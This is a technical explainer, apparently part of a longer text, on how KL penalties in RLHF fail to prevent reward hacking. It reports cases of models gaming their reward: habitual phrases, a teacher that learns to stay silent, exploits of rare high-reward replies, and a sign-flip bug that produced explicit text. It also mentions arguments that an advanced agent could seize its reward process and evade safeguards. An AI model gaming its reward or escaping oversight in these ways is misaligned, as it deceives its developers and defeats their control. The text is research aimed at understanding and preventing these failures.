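| Counselling, evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The evolving penalties reduced the decline and also raised the best score, so they did more than delay the hacking. GLM 5.2 both proposed the rules and gave the main counselling scores, which could have favoured the method. But the gap was similar with Kimi K3 as the judge, with final scores of 4.06 and 3.54. The training loss in both conditions already included a KL regulariser, so the experiment tested the effect of adding the rules to a KL regulariser. It did not compare the rules with a carefully tuned KL penalty.

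The habits were often harmless in a single reply. In training with the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the habits on the list.

Multi-turn conversations might have exposed such repetition, because the reward model's input would include the earlier replies. Baldo and colleagues tested this with a simulated patient and up to four counsellor replies per conversation. The reward model's score still rose while the benchmark score fell, and some of the same habits appeared, including asking several questions in one reply. The evolving penalties again kept the benchmark score high.

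They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known habits, to an original set of about 30,000. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test data, compared with 78.5% for the old one. A policy trained on it still ended in reward hacking, mostly through different habits. Checking during training avoids having to start again each time, but it requires a second model to read every reply, and it can only penalise a habit that has already begun to spread.

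## How can a model stay close to its reference and still behave badly?

Gao and colleagues found that quality fell after the policy had moved a long way from its starting model. But a policy can also behave badly at a small KL divergence, because the divergence is an average and measures only how improbable the replies are under the starting model. A policy might write ordinary replies 99.9% of the time and receive an enormous, undeserved reward on the rest. Or it might adopt a simple but bad pattern, such as saying nothing, which adds some divergence at the start but almost none as it continues.

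The same formula gives the cost of both. Suppose that a certain kind of reply has probability $q$ under the reference policy and $p$ under the trained policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The trained policy reaches this minimum if it keeps the reference's relative probabilities among replies of that kind, and also among all other replies.

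| Reference probability | New probability | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 6.9 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1 in a trillion | 100% | 27.6 |

If a model always gives a reply that its reference would give one time in a trillion, its KL divergence from the reference is still only 27.6 nats. The divergence doesn't depend on the content of the replies or how much harm they do.

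### Rare replies with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed what happens when a reward model occasionally makes a huge mistake. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly large values become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential function, so that for every $a > 0$

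$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at} \Pr(U > t) = \infty.$$

Financial returns are a well-known example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their main theorem applies when the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. For any target average proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. This holds whether or not the error is independent of the true reward. The version for language models assumes that the policy's choices alone determine the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Single replies fit these assumptions, but a conversation with a person does not quite fit them because the person's messages are unpredictable.

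For a worked example, suppose that the reference policy's reply earns more than $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, for any $t$ above 1. Replies that earn more than 1,000,000 then have a total probability of $10^{-12}$, or one in a trillion. Now move 0.1% of the policy's probability to those replies. The divergence is

$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats.}$$

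If one reply in 1,000 earns a reward of a million, the average reward rises by at least about 1,000. At a beta of 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.002 from that gain. If the extreme rewards are errors, the people using the model don't benefit from them, and the other 999 replies look the same as before.

With more extreme replies, the policy can gain as much reward with even less divergence. If it moves only one millionth of its probability to replies with rewards above a billion, the average reward again rises by at least 1,000, but the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues extend this in their proof by moving a probability of $c/t$ to the replies with rewards above $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, while the divergence falls to zero as $t$ grows. With a tail like this, the penalised objective has no maximum at any beta. The formula for the best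 policy also fails, because the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference is infinite.

The result is very different if the reward has an exponential tail, so that a reply from the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$. Moving 0.1% of the probability to replies that score above a million then produces a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. If the divergence is limited to 0.02 nats, no policy can raise the average reward by more than about 0.21, compared with 1,000 or more under the heavy tail.

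Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. They also proved that lowering the penalty weight beta towards zero raises the true reward of the best policy without bound if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper bound, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

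The worst case occurs when the true reward is light-tailed but an error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the KL divergence falls to zero, which leaves the true reward no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

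The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the worked example, two million sampled replies would have about a 0.0002% chance of including one with a reward above a million. But they would probably include one with a reward above 1,000, and training would reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed beta, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow large, in which case the true reward could also rise.

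They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues does. A policy can then make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by giving worse ordinary replies. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, worse ordinary replies reduce the total reward less. They base this argument on a toy model described in words and did not test it in training.

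### Measurements of reward models

The risk of this failure in real training depends on how the errors of real reward models are distributed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts both looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that produces random tokens.

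Sampling cannot reveal replies as rare as one in a trillion, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs by repeatedly replacing tokens to increase the score. The best input they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The policy would gain very little reward for a large increase in KL divergence, the opposite of the worked example.

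These results suggest that those two reward models were not at risk of this failure. They also suggest that the errors are light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total score heavy-tailed too. The search could still have missed rare exploits, because there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences. A reward model with a limited context can produce only finitely many scores, so its scores are always bounded, but the theory is still useful if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

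Optimizing a reward can also fail when its error is light-tailed. The theorem that light-tailed error is safe requires the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think this is false in practice. They give an example where quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds a normally distributed error, with a wider spread than quality itself, to replies within one standard deviation of average quality, and adds no error to the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to mediocre replies with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality back to where it started.

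Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, but they also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that exploitation doesn't need heavy tails. On their judges' scale of 0 to 9, changing 0.1% of replies could raise the average score by at most 0.009, so the policies had to change their usual replies to gain more than that.

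Heavy tails are a more plausible problem when the reward comes from the outside world. A sales chatbot rewarded with revenue might earn most of its reward from a few very large orders. Bounding the reward prevents unlimited gains, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error when extreme outcomes matter. If a trading agent's reward is cut off at a maximum and a minimum, the agent has no reason to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

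### Penalties on large probability ratios

The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend heavily penalizes the exploit in the worked example. The divergence is about a million both for the move to 0.1% and for the version that moves one millionth of the probability to replies with rewards above a billion, so choosing rarer replies no longer reduces it. They also propose comparing how often policies reach each state, but that would not solve this problem if the measure were still KL divergence.

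The Rényi divergence connects the KL and chi-squared divergences. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as its order approaches 1, and at order 2 it equals the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios between the model and its reference. In the example, the exploit produces a divergence of 13.8 nats at order 2, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

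*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. The proof covers tails such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, which shrink more slowly than an exponential, but not the even heavier $t^{-2}$ tail in the example.

They then tested the penalties in training. They made the reward tails heavier by raising each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, because common open reward models looked roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The change preserves the ranking of replies but makes extreme scores much more influential. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the altered scores and measured quality with a stronger reward model. With the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved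 away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, quality usually rose and levelled off.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unaltered and trained a policy to attack a reward model with token strings that didn't have to make sense. The reward model received only the reply, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail as training went on, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. So a reward model whose scores appear light-tailed on ordinary text may produce heavier-tailed scores once a policy starts to exploit it.

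Every run used a beta of 1, which somewhat favours the Rényi penalties. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same pair of policies, so the same beta gives a stronger penalty. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger penalty. A KL run with a higher beta would have been a fairer comparison.

### A reference that only predicts people

A policy can also exploit the reference model itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Developers may trust those people to avoid certain behaviour, but the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model's predictions of what they would write.

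Suppose support staff never insult customers, but the reference model has seen few conversations of a certain kind and gives an insult a probability of 1% in them. The staff's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats, so the reference predicts the staff well. A policy that copies the reference exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the staff, because the policy sometimes insults customers and the staff never do.

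The first proposition in Cohen and colleagues is that two distributions can each have a tiny divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distances, does not obey the triangle inequality. Training a model to predict people minimises the divergence of people's behaviour from the model's predictions. That strongly penalises the model for ruling out things people do, but only weakly for allowing things they never do.

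Their main theorem shows how much a capable policy could gain from such mistakes. It uses an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might be generating the data and updates the weights as data arrive. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The theorem also involves an unprecedented event, which is anything that has not happened before and that a program can detect, such as a conversation reaching its millionth word.

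Let $\xi$ be the predictor, $U$ the reward objective, $E$ an unprecedented event that has just happened, and $h$ the history so far. For any value $v$ below the highest achievable reward, some policy earns more than $v$ with a divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) \text{ bits.}$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object, and $d$ is a constant for some general-purpose code. The last term is the length of a number that the program needs for its search, and choosing a convenient $v$ can make it shorter. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

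The proof takes any program that predicts people well and adds an instruction to stop imitating them once $E$ happens and instead choose whatever earns the most reward. The new program is only slightly longer, so its initial weight is only moderately lower. Both programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data from before then cannot change their relative weights. If the addition takes 30 bits, the altered programs have at least about a billionth of the weight of the originals when $E$ happens. The predictor therefore gives at least that much probability to a sudden switch to reward-seeking.

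A reinforcement learning policy can make the switch certain. In this example, its total KL divergence from the reference would be at most about 21 nats, whether it then acted for a hundred steps or a million. It can also imitate the reference exactly while it waits for a suitable event, which adds no divergence, and so keep all the divergence it is allowed for the switch.

More training data helps little. It affects the bound only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, some very large numbers have short descriptions, so there are always simple milestones still to be reached.

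The theorem shows that a high-reward policy can have a low divergence, but not that high reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base the claim of harm on separate arguments that an advanced agent could earn near-maximal reward by taking control of the process that supplies it. A flawed reward for dialogue would cause a milder version of this problem.

They also found that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event, is a much worse measure to limit than KL divergence. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more probable, even if the reference copies the trusted people perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

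### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained to predict text, served as the reference policy and also played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, and the teacher was trained to maximise its total reward over the episode.

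They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on each token's divergence, but no setting worked. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent that, the teacher never began to improve. In a hypothetical case, a bad strategy adds 20 nats of divergence and 10 points of reward over an episode, so the penalty coefficient, beta, must exceed 0.5 to outweigh the gain. If the episode is twice as long and the strategy adds 20 points for the same divergence, beta must exceed 1, which may also outweigh the small improvements at the start of learning.

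They therefore gave the teacher a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. At each token, the policy chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use. The program then mixed the policy's preferred token probabilities with the reference model's until the divergence matched the chosen amount. After the policy picked a token, the program subtracted the token's log-ratio from the budget. They trained with PPO for six million steps, raising the budget gradually from zero over the first three million.

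The teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student tended to reply with an empty turn too, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. A cheerful reply would score higher, but empty turns use few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode. For instance, if a normal exchange took 40 tokens and an empty one took 8, 256 tokens would hold either six normal exchanges worth at most 6 points or 32 empty ones worth 16.

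With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish silence. The reference model then predicted more silence, so each further empty turn added very little to the KL divergence. The teacher also learned to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee empty turns, but it still used almost all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

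Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the policy with less training or a smaller budget:

| Comparison | First policy judged better | First policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

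The 95% confidence intervals extend between 2 and 5 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain these preferences.

The experiment also illustrates the gap between the reference model and the people it predicts. A policy can make a behaviour certain while staying within 10 nats of the reference if the reference gives that behaviour a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, although it stayed within 10 nats of the reference. They could not directly measure its distance from those people.

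The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can, with little KL divergence, redirect a predictive model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. But the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best strategy, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the trained part of the policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. Cohen and colleagues describe both the reference and the training as too weak to show the failure that the theorem predicts.

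There were only three runs with a 20-nat budget and four with a 10-nat budget. One of the 10-nat runs was discarded because its policy earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense in a study of what a well-optimised policy does within a budget, but it means the reported results overstate how reliably training with a 10-nat budget leads to silence.

### Total and per-token divergence

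Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and trained the policies for another three million steps. They kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The share of empty teacher turns stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and increased with the 20-nat budget. If divergence per token determined how strange a policy looked, this share should have fallen.

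Switching to a bad pattern adds to the KL divergence only once, and the policy can then follow that pattern for the rest of the conversation, so the average per token falls as the conversation gets longer. A switch that adds 10 nats averages 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.005 over 2,000. A developer who watches only the average would think the longer conversation was closer to the reference, even though more of it followed the bad pattern.

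Limits per token have the same weakness. A limit of 0.04 nats per token allows about 10 nats over 256 tokens and 80 nats over 2,000 tokens. At 80 nats, a policy could always produce a behaviour to which the reference assigns a probability of about $10^{-35}$. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence. This matters most for training on whole conversations, where the total can be large even when the average per token is small.

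A total budget does not measure harm either. A policy with a slightly warmer tone than the reference might diverge by 0.02 nats at every token, which adds up to 40 nats over 2,000 tokens, twice the budget that was enough to produce the silent teacher. Any limit that allows this harmless change in tone throughout a long conversation also allows a switch to something worse.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests checking text at several scales, for example by also comparing summaries of conversations. The summary "the teacher never answered" would look unusual even if most tokens in the conversation did not. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether the reference model gives such summaries a low probability.

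### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which gives a low probability to any action that people might never take. It is based on an earlier imitation learning method. The predictor ranks the possible models of human behaviour by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Each action gets the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps assigns to that action.

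Suppose that three models remain. They give reply A probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and reply B probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The pessimistic reference takes the lowest probability for each reply, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the system asks a person for help. The system asks more often when the models disagree more.

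If $\alpha$ is small enough, the true model of the people very probably always stays in the set. The pessimistic reference then never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, so a policy's divergence from the people can't be larger than its divergence from the reference. For example, a policy within 10 nats of this reference is also within 10 nats of the people. An ordinary predictive reference doesn't guarantee this. If the people would never take an action, the pessimistic reference gives it zero probability, and no finite limit on divergence allows the policy to take it.

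Nobody has built such a reference for a language model, because the exact method requires far too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the group might miss an important possibility. The system would also need people available to answer its requests. According to the theory, these requests become rarer over time, but in an extreme case the reference could give every action zero probability and leave the policy unable to act.

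Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that staying close to human behaviour works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. One participant argues that people can judge an outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have thought of the steps to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit what a very capable system achieves, but they expect it to allow performance somewhat above the human level.

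*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a similar idea without a KL penalty. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever its predicted future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system.

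The proof uses the same kind of uncertainty that made the predictive reference exploitable. Some short programs fit all the past data but predict a reward of $-L$ forever after a new event happens, and the agent cannot rule them out. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes event $E$ before a mentor has done so. Protecting against an event that takes 10 more bits to describe requires an $L$ about 1,000 times as large, and the theoretical limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows by the same factor.

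This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it avoids good new actions along with bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also mention that the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

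## Can the way the KL penalty is computed mislead training?

Errors in computing the KL penalty can weaken it, remove it or turn it into a reward for drifting from the reference model. Trainers can only estimate the divergence from sampled replies, and the estimate can be badly wrong if those replies were not sampled according to the policy's own probabilities. Even an accurate estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction, because training follows the estimate's gradient, which may be wrong even when its value is right.

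### Negative estimates

The usual estimate of the KL penalty is the log-ratio of each sampled reply, which is often negative for a single sample. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives 0.8 to token A and 0.2 to token B. The log-ratio is then −0.47 for token A and 0.92 for token B. Half of all samples give a negative estimate, but the average is 0.22 nats.

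The true divergence cannot be negative. Let $u$ be the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The logarithm of a positive number is never larger than the number minus one, so

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log u(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(y) - 1] \le 0.$$

The last step works because averaging $u$ over the policy's own samples cancels $\pi$ and leaves a sum of reference probabilities, which is at most 1.

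The proof fails if the samples come from somewhere else. Text generators often alter the policy's probabilities before choosing a token, for example by excluding unlikely tokens or enforcing a minimum length. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the generator really samples from, the average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

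The KL estimate is negative whenever the reference model predicts the generator's text better than the policy does. The trainer subtracts beta times the estimate from the reward, so a negative estimate becomes a bonus. The policy can increase this bonus by giving low probability to the text that the generator produces.

Suppose a generator blocks the end token, the special token that closes a reply, for the first 20 tokens. The policy learns to give the end token 99% of its probability and divides the other 1% among the remaining tokens in the same proportions as the reference. The generator discards the end token and rescales the rest, so the text is what the reference would have produced. But the trainer records each token as about 100 times less probable under the policy than under the reference, a log-ratio of −4.6. Over 20 tokens the KL estimate is −92 nats, which adds a bonus of 9.2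 to the reward at a beta of 0.1. Raising the end token to 99.99% doubles the bonus. The true divergence is large and positive. If the reference gives the end token a probability of 0.1%, the divergence is about 6.8 nats at the first token alone.

Hugging Face warns about this in the *Training FAQ* for TRL, its open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning. The FAQ also covers top-k sampling, in which the generator chooses only among the k most probable tokens. The policy can spread its probability more evenly, so that the top tokens become less probable than under the reference but still get chosen. Hugging Face recommends plain sampling during training, with no minimum length and no excluded tokens.

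In the minimum-length case, the exploit requires the model to give the blocked end token a high probability. A 2024 version of the FAQ gets this backwards, describing a model that gives the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. In the example above, lowering the end token's probability from 0.1% to zero would add about 0.001 nats per token to the estimate, a tiny penalty. The FAQ's recommended settings are still sound.

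Leandro von Werra, who created TRL, ran into such exploits. The model took advantage of several features of the standard generation function, so von Werra wrote a simpler one for training.

A safer way to impose a rule on the text is to put it in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations with a full stop near the end, so during training they sampled normally and gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without one. They also wanted less random text than GPT-2 normally produces, so they built the lower randomness into the initial model, and the policy, the reference and the sampler all used the same probabilities. In its current *PPO Trainer* documentation, Hugging Face similarly recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that lacks an end token.

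Mismatches can arise even with plain sampling. Many developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another, built for numerical precision. The two should assign identical probabilities to the same text, but in practice they differ slightly. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* corrects for this by default, reweighting samples according to the probabilities the two programs assign them.

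*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on one of its open models, describes a fix for the problem caused by samplers that exclude unlikely tokens. The trainer saves which tokens were permitted at each step and applies the same restriction when computing the policy's probabilities. In the example of the blocked end token, this would rescale the policy's remaining 1% to 100%, and the bonus would disappear. DeepSeek introduced the method to stabilise training in general, and reports that it helped the model keep to a consistent language.

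### A bug that reversed two signs

In another accident, the KL penalty kept working and made the outcome worse. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They would normally have expected this to produce gibberish, because PPO maximises a combined reward that includes the KL penalty, and reversing all of it would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL term. The policy still stayed close to natural language, so the two reversals evidently cancelled for that term.

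In effect, training maximised $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The best policy for that objective gives each text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(-r/\beta)$, which favours the fluent text that human judges like least. The researchers had told the judges to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every human judge a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

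In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert advises watching the KL divergence during training, since a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. That check would probably have missed this bug, because the penalty was still limiting the divergence.

### Three estimators

John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold reward experiments, described three ways of estimating KL divergence in a 2020 blog post, and training libraries have widely adopted them. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, they are

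$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

K1 is the ordinary log-ratio. In the two-token example, the estimators give these values:

| | Policy | Reference | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Token B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Average | | | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

K1 and K3 both have the correct average, because $u - 1$ averages zero over the policy's samples. K2's average is slightly off. K3 varies less between tokens than K1. It is also never negative, so it would have ruled out the bonus for the blocked end token. In that case, $u$ is about 100 for each emitted token, and the K3 penalty would be about 94 nats per token.

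In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that these properties make K3 the best choice. They point out that K3's variance can be infinite when the two models differ greatly on rare text. Their main objection is that an estimator's accuracy does not determine how well it works as a penalty, since training uses only its gradient.

### The reward and the loss

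A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ increases a quantity fastest. For any estimator $k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla_\theta k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)].$$

The first part describes how the estimate changes for a fixed piece of text, and the second describes how the policy changes which text it produces. Trainers usually compute only one. If they put the estimator in the loss, the function the software differentiates, they get the first part, because the software treats the sampled text as fixed. If they subtract the estimator from the reward, they get the second part, because a reward is only a number attached to the text. PPO traditionally uses K1 in the reward, while GRPO uses K3 in the loss.

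Putting K1 in the loss provides no penalty at all. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of K1 is just $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The reference model no longer affects the updates. In each one, the penalty lowers the probability of whatever the policy sampled, whether or not the reference model would have produced it. These changes cancel on average, but they add random noise to each update, and a higher beta amplifies the noise.

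The same calculation explains why K1 works in the reward. The first part of its gradient is zero, so the second part is the whole gradient. K2 in the loss gives the same gradient, because the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ is $-\log u$ times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. Its gradient is therefore correct, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

For every arrangement, the penalty's gradient is some number times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. A positive number lowers the sampled token's probability and a negative number raises it:

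| Policy's probability compared with the reference's | K1 in reward, or K2 in loss | K1 in loss | K3 in loss | K3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | 1 | −99 | 94 |
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 1 | 0.99 | 3.6 |

K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction but with the wrong strength. It pushes very hard to restore tokens that the policy has nearly abandoned, but its push against tokens that the policy now overuses can never exceed 1. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that, for a single choice, it minimises the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, instead of the intended one. They regard this as a bug that happens to have a useful effect, since the restraint comes entirely from the term $u - 1$, which was meant to reduce variance.

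The reversed divergence has a different best policy, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three replies from the first section, the best policies under the intended and reversed penalties are almost the same at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 1$, the rare, high-scoring reply C has a probability of 12% under the intended penalty and 62% under the reversed one.

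This matters for reward hacking, because the reversed divergence hardly depends on how rare an exploit was under the reference. Moving half of the policy's probability to a reply that has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference adds about 13 nats to the ordinary KL divergence but only 0.7 nats to the reversed one. The reversed divergence mainly penalises the policy for giving low probability to replies that are likely under the reference.

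Using K3 in the reward is worse. If the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference does, K3 gives a large penalty, and training then makes the token even rarer, which increases the penalty again. K3 is also nearly flat close to the reference, so it does little to restrain the policy until the policy has already moved away.

### Tests of the four arrangements

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with beta set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. A program checked the answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. The results concern stability and accuracy, and may not carry over to dialogue.

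| Arrangement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable, highest accuracy of the four |
| K1 in loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of beta |
| K3 in reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| K3 in loss | Close to that of the reversed divergence | Stable, lower accuracy |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every beta except 0.1. Qwen was more robust, and when its training was stable, it performed about as well as it did with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

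Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable arrangements on other tests. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen's accuracy on college physics, chemistry and biology questions was on average 19.06% higher, in relative terms, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. On mathematics the gain was 6.21%. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but only Qwen gained more outside the training subject than within it.

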